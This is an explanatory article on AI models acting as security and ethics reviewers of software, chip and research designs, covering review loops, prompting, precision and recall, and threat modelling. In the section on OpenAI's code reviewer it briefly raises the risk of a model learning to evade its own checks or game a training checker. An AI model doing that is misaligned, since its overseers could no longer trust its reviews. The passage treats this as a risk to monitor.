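# AI models as security and ethics reviewers in automated design

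## What an AI design reviewer is and what it replaces

An AI design reviewer is an AI model that examines a design for one kind of problem and reports what it finds before anyone builds or releases the result. A design here is anything that specifies what someone will build or do, such as a list of requirements, a software architecture, program code, a chip description or a research protocol. The reviewer is usually a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, given a role prompt, an instruction to act as a particular expert such as a security engineer or an ethics advocate. Often another AI model wrote the design. Companies and research groups now use these reviewers for work that security specialists, senior programmers and ethics boards have long done by hand. Most of this happens in software, though chip designers and scientists have begun to try it.

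### The review loop

A designer model drafts the design. One or more AI reviewers read the draft and return findings, each of which identifies a problem and usually includes its location in the design, its severity and a suggested fix. The designer model revises the draft, and the reviewers review it again. The loop may end after a fixed number of rounds, when the reviewers have nothing more to report, or at a gate, a point the design cannot pass without approval from a person or a model.

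*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes one such loop. The project used AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) to prove mathematically that xv6, a small operating system, behaves correctly. One agent had to plan the proofs for the part that keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. It spent about two days repeatedly finding faults in its plan and revising it, and asking it to step back and rethink did not help. The team then gave all its documents to a second agent, which quickly found deep problems that made the plan unworkable, and a third agent found problems that the second had missed. The plan went back and forth between the first agent and the two reviewers about ten times in a few hours, and every round turned up something new. The first agent then finished the proofs in one pass of about two hours.

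This is a single anecdote without a control, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from having separate reviewers. Unlike most design processes, the project also had a proof checker, which would have rejected an invalid proof no matter how many agents had approved the plan.

*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) compares several versions of the loop on the same software architecture tasks. The designer model is assigned the role of a senior systems architect and must fill in 12 sections, from capacity estimates to security. In the baseline, it refines its own work for three rounds against a scoring guide, with no outside reviewer. Other versions add a second copy of the same model (Google's Gemini reviewing Gemini), a different model (OpenAI's GPT-OSS reviewing Gemini), a reviewer that can only accept or reject, or a panel of three specialists in security, scalability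 and reliability.

### Designs in software, chips and research

In software, the most familiar case is the pull request, a proposed code change that its author submits for review before it is merged. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a product that sends a team of agents to every pull request. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, rank the remaining bugs by severity and post comments. In one case, they marked a one-line change that looked routine as critical because it would have broken the service's login checks. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

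Chip designers write their circuits in languages such as Verilog, so a language model can read a chip design much as it reads a program. The prompt for the reviewer in *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) begins "You are a hardware security expert". The reviewer receives the Verilog code, a summary of it, and entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of known types of flaw. It checks the code against one entry at a time and extracts the lines responsible for any weakness it finds.

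*An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026) presents a research system that drafts designs for tiny robots with biological components. A checker looks for conflicts between the modules, three review agents examine the proposal, and a rule-based program compares the final report with the list of parts the system retrieved. This last step requires no judgement, and it catches invented parts that a reader might miss in a persuasive report.

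### The human practices behind it

Threat modelling comes earliest in the life of a system and needs no finished code. A team writes down or draws how the system works, then asks what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team has done a good enough job. Fifteen practitioners set out this version in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* The team ends up with a list of threats and, according to Tufts University, typically a prioritised list of improvements to the concept, requirements, design or implementation.

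Code review happens later, once there is code to read. A second programmer reads a change, comments on it, and approves it or sends it back. In a security code review, the reviewer looks specifically for weaknesses an attacker could use. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which review, besides finding defects, spreads knowledge through a team, brings in newcomers and serves as a form of governance. An AI reviewer that only matched a human at finding bugs would not do those other jobs.

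Ethics committees developed in medicine and universities. Before a study begins, a committee reads the protocol, weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefit, checks how the researchers will obtain consent, and approves the study, demands changes or refuses it. Some companies have a looser equivalent. At Meta, teams of reviewers used to check whether each new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or worsen the spread of misleading content, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a report by Allyn and Bond (2025) for the US broadcaster NPR.

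These practices differ in how much power they give reviewers. A threat model is advice that a team may ignore, while an ethics committee can stop a study. Meta's human assessors could also block an update, because it needed their approval to reach users. In the process described in internal documents seen by Allyn and Bond, a product team would instead fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Automating a review can therefore change both who looks for problems and who can reject a design.

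### Why organisations want to automate review

The most obvious reason to use an AI reviewer is the volume of code. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that AI was generating about 50% of new code at Google by early 2026, and warns that current systems often produce insecure code. At Anthropic, code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and human review became a bottleneck, with many pull requests skimmed rather than read properly. After the company introduced its AI reviewer, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and they count comments rather than flaws.

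Delay and the shortage of experts are harder to separate. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Protti (2026), its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of that paperwork and in most cases makes a first pass, which the experts check, leaving them more time for new and difficult cases. According to the documents behind the NPR report, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of assessments. Meta objected to the report, and its deputy chief privacy officer told IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

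Human review of AI-written work can also be limited. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the only person who looked was the developer who had invoked the agent. The figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. But the share of merged agent-written changes that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. The comparison between agent-written and human-written code can also reverse if the developer who invoked the agent is counted as an independent reviewer.

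### Security questions and ethics questions

Security review means checking whether someone could misuse or break the design, and ethics review means checking whom the design would harm or treat unfairly, even when it works as intended.

A program that decides loan applications has a security flaw if an applicant can read a stranger's file by changing one digit in a web address, and anyone can confirm the flaw by trying it. The same program might also, without any break-in or malfunction, refuse recent immigrants twice as often as everyone else because it turns down people with short credit histories. The refusal rates are a matter of fact, but whether they are unfair depends on what a lender owes its applicants and what the alternatives would cost, and informed people disagree about both.

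Security findings can often be checked. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a model first lists possible weaknesses in a chip. It then writes a testbench, a program that feeds signals into a simulated copy of the chip and checks how it responds. If any test fails, the design goes to repair; otherwise it passes. The check depends on the quality of the tests, which a model also writes, so the paper advises reviewing them for errors. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, but failing to find one does not prove that the design is sound. A reviewer also can't run tests on a software architecture that exists only on paper.

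Builders of ethics reviewers have no test to run, so they tend to use a list of criteria instead. A list makes the reviewer's job manageable, but whoever wrote it has already made most of the ethical decisions. An engineer at Anthropic who built an agent to grade another agent's work had the same difficulty with matters of taste, and had to turn questions like "is this design good?" into criteria concrete enough to score. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for research ethics. It describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce scientific papers automatically. Before a paper comes out, an ethics reviewer compares it with norms from two AI conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, though by then any experiment has already happened.

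It also leaves open how to tell whether the reviewer is right. Zhu and colleagues report that their whole system, which has four safety mechanisms including the ethics reviewer, improves safety by about 35% over earlier AI-scientist systems. They also ran a human evaluation, but the 35% figure comes largely from GPT-4o, which scored the work using a prompt similar to the one the ethics reviewer had already used to vet it.

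EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, argues that understanding a product's technical structure is not enough to assess its risks, which also requires knowing the context in which people will use it and whom it will affect. This seems right about a reviewer that sees only code. It is a weaker objection to one that also receives a good account of the users, though somebody has to write that account.

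### Recall, precision and ground truth

Scoring a reviewer requires a ground truth, which is a list of the problems actually in the designs. Researchers get this list by planting flaws, using old designs whose flaws were discovered later, or asking experts. Recall is the share of those real problems that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of its findings that are real problems. Both measures are needed because a reviewer can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or perfect precision by flagging only the most blatant flaw.

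Suppose a company has 1,000 designs and 50 of them are seriously flawed. Its AI reviewer catches 60% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is 30 out of 125, or 24%, so about three flags in four are false alarms. Of the 875 designs that pass, 20 are still seriously flawed. Approval therefore cuts the chance of a serious flaw by a little more than half, from 5% for a design picked at random before review to about 2.3%, but it falls well short of guaranteeing that a design is sound.

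If p is the share of designs that are flawed, r is the reviewer's recall, and f is the share of sound designs it wrongly flags, then the probability that an approved design is flawed is p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. Both this probability and the reviewer's precision depend on p, which is unrelated to how good the reviewer is. If only 10 of the 1,000 designs were flawed, the same reviewer would catch 6 and raise 99 false alarms, so its precision would drop below 6%. Precision measured on a test set full of planted flaws may therefore be much higher than the precision engineers will see at work.

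Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is evidence of high precision if engineers consistently mark the incorrect findings. It doesn't measure recall, because problems the reviewer missed produce no findings to mark.

### How common reviewer roles are

The best count so far of AI reviewers comes from security research. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. In 15% of the systems, a language model serves as critic, verifier or judge of another component's output, while 74% have a planner. RepoAudit, a code-auditing system in the survey, has a validator that checks whether a suspected bug could actually occur before accepting the report.

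Even fewer of the systems (13%) include any point at which a human reviews the work, while 95% can run fully autonomously. The two groups overlap because some systems work in more than one way. Nie and colleagues recorded only what each paper explicitly describes, so they may have missed some reviewers and human checks. The percentages are at best a rough guide to design review, because most of the systems attack, scan or repair existing software and few review a design before anyone builds it.

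Of the papers in the survey, 34% report precision, recall or a score that combines them. Just 16% use labels verified by experts or against a trusted reference, and 12% compare the system with people.

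## How a general model is made into an expert reviewer

Most AI reviewers begin as an ordinary language model with a long prompt. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reproduces the prompt used by DeepSec, an open-source security scanner from Vercel Labs. It opens with "You are a world-class security researcher", then defines severity levels, lists about 27 kinds of vulnerability and describes which suspicious-looking code to ignore. Builders can also give the model published standards or past reviews, let it read all of a project's code instead of only the changes, let it run programs, or train it specifically to review. Almost all the evidence on how much each of these helps comes from software, and it concerns bugs and security flaws, not ethics.

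### The role prompt

The role prompt is the easiest part to add, since it can be a single sentence. In *Let the Trial Begin* (2025), which stages vulnerability detection as a mock trial, one agent's prompt consists of "You are the Security Researcher", an instruction to list every potential vulnerability in some code, and a format for the answer. The role adds no facts about security and at most changes how the model uses what it learned in training. Four experiments since August 2025 have tested whether assigning a role makes answers more accurate, though none was meant to measure design review.

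*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight (downloadable) models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics, all with checkable answers. Adding a line such as "You are an expert in biology" helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Matching the expert to the subject hardly mattered, as accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points with each step from an unrelated expert to a related one to the right one. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower accuracy by almost 30 points, which is a reason not to write a backstory for a reviewer.

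Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found less favourable results when they tested six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On a benchmark of open-ended answers scored out of ten, expert roles lowered coding scores by 0.65 and raised scores for extracting information by the same amount. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. In models trained on another model's worked reasoning, every role, whatever its subject, improved reasoning and coding scores, so the extra text probably mattered more than the expertise.

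The other two experiments used open-ended tasks. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring the answers out of five. Assigning a generic expert role left accuracy unchanged at 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used requests in which real users had assigned a role, and ran each with and without the role on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the role, expert depth rose in seven of the eight models. The correctness of claims about the subject rose by 4.5 points in GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

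Ji and colleagues also tested whether the models still followed instructions about length, required words and output format. When the prompt included a role, compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. Some of these instructions were artificial (one was to use no commas), so the drop may be smaller for a normal review prompt. But many builders add a role sentence by habit, and a large drop matters for a reviewer, which depends on instructions about what to report and in what form.

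Giving a model an expert role usually makes its answers read more like an expert's, but has a small and inconsistent effect on whether they are correct. Two of the four studies used AI judges to score depth, and such judges may partly reward technical vocabulary. Human readers may too, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert roles can lead users to overestimate a model's reliability.

*HALURust* (2025), a study of vulnerability detection in the programming language Rust, reports a contrary result. A plain request to find vulnerabilities gave accuracy of 40% to 55%, barely better than guessing, but giving the model the role of a "Rust security expert" brought substantial gains with every model tested. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other experiments. If the original prompt is poor, a role that names both the language and the kind of problem gives the model some information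 about what to look for, as a checklist does.

### Checklists, severity levels and exclusions

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, by Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024), is the closest there is to a direct comparison between giving a model a role and giving it a checklist of flaws to look for. They collected 534 code files from four open-source projects in which human reviewers had pointed out a security defect, ran each combination of model and prompt three times, and graded the answers by hand. One prompt asked the model to act as a code reviewer for the named project. Another assigned no role but listed ten broad classes of weakness from the CWE catalogue.

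The list worked best for GPT-4 in ChatGPT. The best prompt for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the study, included the commit message, in which the programmer describes the change, and told the model to think step by step. It had neither a role nor a list. The role prompt was not the best for either model, although the role it assigned, "code reviewer of this project", is more modest than "world-class expert". Yu and colleagues caution that a list may lead the model to miss defects outside the list's categories.

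*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) tests two parts of a review prompt separately. Removing the list of defect types lowered one of its measures of review quality by 0.80 percentage points, while removing the guidance on how to carry out the review lowered it by 0.10. Both effects are small, but they suggest that telling a model what to look for helps more than telling it how to carry out the review.

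Galea Curmi and Wilde ran four models over about 150 files of a real product whose vulnerabilities were not yet public, first with a short prompt that had no role or checklist and then with the full DeepSec prompt. Each model filtered its own findings before further checks. The table gives averages over two runs. The false-report rate is the share of the remaining findings that the further checks rejected or could not confirm.

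| Model | Confirmed flaws, short prompt | Confirmed flaws, full prompt | False-report rate, short prompt | False-report rate, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 32.3% | 20.8% |

The full prompt helped all four models, although results with the short prompt could shift by a third between runs, so the gain for GPT-5.5 may be noise. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the role, because the full prompt also added severity definitions, a list of flaws and advice on false alarms. Given the weak results for roles alone, the list of flaws and the advice probably accounted for most of the improvement. The longer prompt may also have made some models run longer, since the cost of a GLM-5.1 run rose from about $13 to $71.

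False reports matter because a prompt can raise recall without making the model better at telling flawed code from sound code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with differently worded tasks, some more alarming than others. Recall and the rate of false alarms rose and fell together by nearly equal amounts, while precision barely changed. Models often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the flaw. An instruction to think like an attacker could have the same effect. But with the DeepSec prompt, three of the four models found more real flaws and had a lower rate of false reports. The fourth, GLM-5.1, found more real flaws but also made more false reports.

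Severity levels and exclusions control which findings reach the reader. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes the prompt that Airbnb uses on its own pull requests. The prompt tells the model to sort findings into high, medium and low severity, exclude certain categories, and not report anything in which its confidence is below 0.7. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that such wording can also change how far the reviewer looks before it stops.

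### Standards and past cases

Retrieval adapts the prompt to each design, unlike a fixed checklist. A search program finds documents relevant to the design and adds them to the prompt, as SecureRAG-RTL does with CWE entries for chips. The documents can also be earlier reviews, which the system in *LAURA* (2025) gives to ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek v3 along with the code surrounding the change and detailed guidance. Removing any one of the three made the system's reviews worse, but removing the earlier reviews had the smallest effect.

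*SecureReviewer* (2025) retrieves templates for security comments, which made its comments more relevant to security and easier to act on. This helps the programmer who has to fix the problem, but it is weaker evidence that precedents help a reviewer find problems it would otherwise have missed.

### Access to the repository and running code

A pull request usually shows only the changed lines and a few lines around them. Suppose a change adds a page that shows customer records and has no login check of its own. The page may still be safe if another file already checks every visitor's login. A reviewer that sees only the change has to guess, so it may raise a false alarm or miss a real flaw. A reviewer can check whether the page is protected if it can open the other file, or run the program and request the page without logging in.

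*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's test of this with GPT-5. Human engineers judged the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 could see only the code change, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. This is a better kind of improvement than the one Shahriar and colleagues saw from wording, because recall and precision both rose.

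Invented context is a poor substitute for the real files. Yu and colleagues tried a prompt that had the model write the missing files from the commit message, then review the real file against them. DeepSeek-R1 did better with the commit message and without the invented files.

Giving the model a map of the code also has mixed results. Galea Curmi and Wilde added a summary of which functions call which, and where outside data enters, to the full DeepSec prompt. Only Gemma-4-31B, the smallest of their four models, found more flaws with it, and GLM-5.1 fell from 71.5 to 42. But on 21 C and C++ files from other projects, all four models found slightly more of the known vulnerabilities with the map. The map may help most when a model would not work out the connections itself, and otherwise just lengthen the prompt.

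Some of what a reviewer needs is not in the repository. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, pointed out that the reviewer won't know the developer's specific intentions and often can't see the full environment the code will run in, so it still has to guess at some things.

### Dedicated training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. In *SecureReviewer*, models that had not been fine-tuned often produced irrelevant names, repeated code and meaningless text when asked for a security review. Fine-tuning improved the results substantially, and giving extra weight in training to the words that matter most for security improved them further.

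GPT-5 could already find serious bugs with a default prompt, so OpenAI trained its reviewer mainly to be selective. The resulting model, GPT-5-Codex, made comments that were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI built the reviewer into GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, models that also write code. An earlier OpenAI system, CriticGPT, shaped the method in 2024 but handled only simpler tasks. By late 2025 the new reviewer examined every pull request at OpenAI, and by October it reviewed more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

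Its designers deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because they expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy tool. A finding is worth reporting, on their account, when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing a bug now saves 100 minutes of later work, checking the reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 50 minutes of work through needless changes and lost trust. If the reviewer estimates an 80% chance that the bug is real, reporting it is worth 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 minutes. If the estimate is 30%, the value is 30 − 10 − 35 = −15 minutes, so the reviewer should not report the bug.

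The reviewer should report a finding only when P(correct) is greater than (V + F) / (S + F), where S is the cost saved, V is the cost of checking and F is the cost of a false alarm. In the example, this threshold is 60 / 150, or 40%. Silence always scores zero, even when it leaves a real bug in place, because the formula subtracts nothing for a missed bug. Findings below the threshold score worse than silence on average, so a reviewer that follows the rule doesn't report its less certain suspicions.

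How sure the reviewer has to be depends on how much time the bug would waste. The threshold rises to 86% if the bug would waste only 20 minutes later, but falls to about 1% if it would waste 100 hours, so the reviewer should then mention even a remote possibility. A fixed cut-off like Airbnb's 0.7 would suppress that warning. The rule therefore favours reporting severe flaws more than its emphasis on precision suggests, provided that someone estimates the stakes properly and the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Both conditions are hard to meet. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge the reviewer's comments found this difficult for code they didn't maintain. Even with her own code, Trębacz sometimes thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right.

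Different users would also value the terms differently. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on 406 tasks from open-source projects and weighted the results for different jobs. A head of security cares most about recall on critical flaws, while a head of engineering wants few false alarms, so they can't both choose a model from a single score. OpenAI lets users adjust the balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many findings as possible.

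### What OpenAI's figures measure

The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. This may be because the comments on AI-written code are slightly worse, or because people who delegated the coding are less inclined to act on them.

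A code change after a comment is imperfect evidence that the comment was useful, since an author may alter harmless code to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct warning. Like Anthropic's figure for findings marked as incorrect, it does not measure missed flaws. All three percentages would be the same even if every uncommented pull request contained a serious bug. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes afterwards, which is relevant to missed flaws, but they give no figure. They warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

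The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it might learn to evade its own checks. OpenAI takes the reviewer's similar usefulness on human-written and AI-written code as a sign that this hasn't happened. This evidence is limited, because any bugs that evaded the reviewer would be missing from the comparison.

A separate experiment did measure recall. OpenAI took problems in its own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and tested how many GPT-5.1-Codex would find under different limits on how much it could reason before answering. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. This fits the idea that finding a fault in a finished change takes less searching than writing a correct change. Extra reasoning mostly reduced false alarms.

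But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. A company that cuts its review budget may therefore lose the most recall on the code it relies on AI to write. The test also included only problems that someone had already found, so it can't measure how well the reviewer catches flaws that both the earlier model and the people overlooked.

### Why the checker used in training should be different

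OpenAI also uses automated checks while training models to write code. The checker's verdict on each attempt helps determine the reward, the signal that makes similar attempts more or less likely. At this stage, checking takes very little effort and a false alarm does very little harm, since it doesn't interrupt a developer. The threshold in the reporting rule is therefore close to zero, and it makes sense to flag almost anything that might be wrong. The training checker can also have extra information about the task, which lets it enforce the instructions exactly.

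A deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete specification. If it were as sensitive as the training checker, it would give people too many doubtful comments. But a training checker as restrained as the deployed reviewer would let more bad code earn a reward.

Trębacz and colleagues give another reason to separate the checker used in training from the reviewer that people use. A model that trains against a checker for long enough may learn to pass its checks by, for example, writing overly cautious or stylised code, which could be harder to review later. OpenAI therefore treats reviewing for people as a separate task in Codex's training, and monitors how well the resulting reviewer grades code that Codex itself wrote.

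## Security review of specifications and architectures

Threat modelling is the main method of security review while a design is still a set of requirements or a diagram. In fields such as aviation and healthcare, developers may also have to write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe or secure, for others to review. Researchers have tested AI models on both tasks, almost always for software or software-controlled systems.

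### How threat modelling works

Microsoft's STRIDE is one of the most widely used methods. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which applies only to certain parts of a system.

| Threat | Meaning | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another user or program | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Processes, data flows, data stores |
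| Repudiation | Doing something and later denying it | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable to its users | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access that should be off limits | Processes |

The team starts by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows the external entities that interact with the system, its processes, its data stores, and the data flows that connect them. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines 96 threat models of a service that sends out invoices and payslips. In the service's diagram, an online bank that receives documents is an external entity, the archive where people read their documents is a process, and the database of finished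 documents is a data store.

Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, where data pass between parts it trusts to different degrees, such as the public internet and the company's own servers. It then asks how each applicable threat could occur in each element. In the payslip service, information disclosure could mean that someone guesses the identifier of another person's payslip and opens it.

A modest diagram with 3 external entities, 4 processes, 2 data stores and 10 data flows raises 66 of these questions, and each can lead to several concrete threats. The team therefore has to rank the threats, usually by likelihood and potential damage. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of doing this in an industrial case study. Participants who assessed risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who assessed it last.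 Those who assessed it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier.

Finally, the team chooses countermeasures. The payslip service could check that the person who requests a document is its owner. It could also keep a log to stop users from denying what they did, but this works only if nobody can alter the log. The team may also decide to accept a threat. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) also includes the task of following up on whether the countermeasures have been built.

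### What an AI reviewer does with the documents

Much of the work in threat modelling is reading. Elsharef, Zeng and Gu (2024), in *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models*, cite a case in which people needed 45 hours to produce one threat model, even under the best conditions. Their system splits design documents into short passages, retrieves the relevant ones and has Meta's Llama 2 answer questions such as how the design protects data in transit. It also searches a US government database of known vulnerabilities for keywords from the documents. Two people judged more than 75% of its answers to 72 questions acceptable. Llama 2, released in 2023, is far weaker than current models, so the result mainly shows that this part of the job was feasible early on.

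Language models can add more in describing threats. A conventional tool applies the STRIDE table mechanically and reports that "User can be spoofed". The slides *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, contrast this with a language model's description of an attacker who gets past facial recognition with a good photograph or video of the user. Designers can see from the second description what they need to defend against.

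Some systems suggest countermeasures as well as identifying threats. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that expand each threat into an attack tree, a breakdown of the ways an attacker could carry it out. The agents link the attacks to a catalogue of known techniques and suggest defences.

Ranking threats is harder to automate from documents alone. A model can assign a severity to every threat, but a design document seldom records how much an outage would cost the business or who might want to attack the system.

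Documents leave out much else, and people fill the gaps with assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen found 640 assumptions in their 96 threat models, mostly used to rule out threats. A team can ask the architect whether an assumption is true. An AI reviewer that works only from the documents may have to guess whether the archive checks who owns a payslip, just as a code reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess about the rest of the program.

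*How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives an example of a model guessing at missing context. A model was asked to consult an online security checklist and decide whether a requirement was relevant to security. The requirement was that a user should be able to add, view and remove items on a list. The model couldn't open the checklist, but it rewrote the requirement, changing "a user" to "a privileged user". This would make sense for a list of staff accounts but not for a shopping list, and nothing in the requirement indicated which kind of list it was. It would have been more useful for the model to ask the author.

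### Comparing AI threats with human ones

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) is one of the larger comparisons between AI tools and people. Researchers at Italy's Fondazione Bruno Kessler and elsewhere used six AI tools to generate 56 threat models for two systems with biometric authentication, which recognises people by physical features such as their faces. They compared these threat models with four baselines representing the work of novice and expert human threat modellers.

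The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. Differences between tools depended about as much on the prompt as on the underlying model's reasoning ability. This fits earlier evidence that instructions about what to look for matter, although the prompting methods here included role prompts, worked examples and background knowledge.

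A sentence transformer, a model that converts text into numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, automatically paired the generated threats with the human ones. This makes it practical to score 56 threat models, but the pairings can be wrong. For example, an expert might list malware stealing face data from a user's phone, while a tool lists malware stealing it from the company's server. The sentences are very similar, but the threats need different defences, so a match would give the tool too much credit. A broad threat such as "an attacker could gain access to user data" may also resemble several specific ones without identifying any of them. Conversely, the matcher may fail to pair two descriptions of the same attack if one is much more technical.

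*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a test of OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models' work still lacked the depth and reliability of expert threat models, but they proposed some plausible threats that were not on the list. A score based only on matches with threats that humans had listed would count these extra threats as errors, even if they were valid.

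People also miss many threats, so one expert's threat model is a poor ground truth. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 final-year master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system or a similar one, and counted the incorrect and overlooked threats. The students found the method easy enough to learn, but it took a lot of time and they overlooked many threats. In Van Landuyt and Joosen's exercise, which covered only four of the six STRIDE categories, 91 students listed about seven threats each and five security experts about ten each.

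Recall is particularly hard to measure because someone has to identify the threats that everyone missed. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) therefore reports precision and productivity for human teams but no recall. The experiments with people also used different systems from the biometric study, and most of the participants were students. The AI tools' low scores show that they did not reproduce expert work on those two systems, but don't establish that they would find fewer real threats than an ordinary development team.

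Some published figures for AI tools look much worse, but they measure something narrower. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) tested ChatGPT and two GPT-based tools on banking systems. Their precision was below 0.6 and their recall below 0.30, while a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model adapted to the task exceeded 0.70 on both. The test required tools to select the right codes from NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, so a tool could lose points for choosing the wrong code even if it correctly described the threat and a sensible defence.

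### Scoring against known flaws

Another way to score a threat model is to check it against an application with known flaws. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two deliberately insecure applications built for training and testing. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an imitation bank, had 63. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of each application to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. For each vulnerability, an expert then decided whether at least one generated threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

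ThreMoLIA covered all 7 vulnerabilities in AzureGoat, compared with 4 for Microsoft's tool. In VulnBank, Microsoft's tool covered 35. ThreMoLIA covered 46 with only the data flow diagram, 54 with some project documentation and 52 with more. The two results with documentation together covered 58, so each included vulnerabilities that the other missed. Part of the gap between the tools came from VulnBank's AI customer support, where Microsoft's tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities and the best ThreMoLIA runs covered them all.

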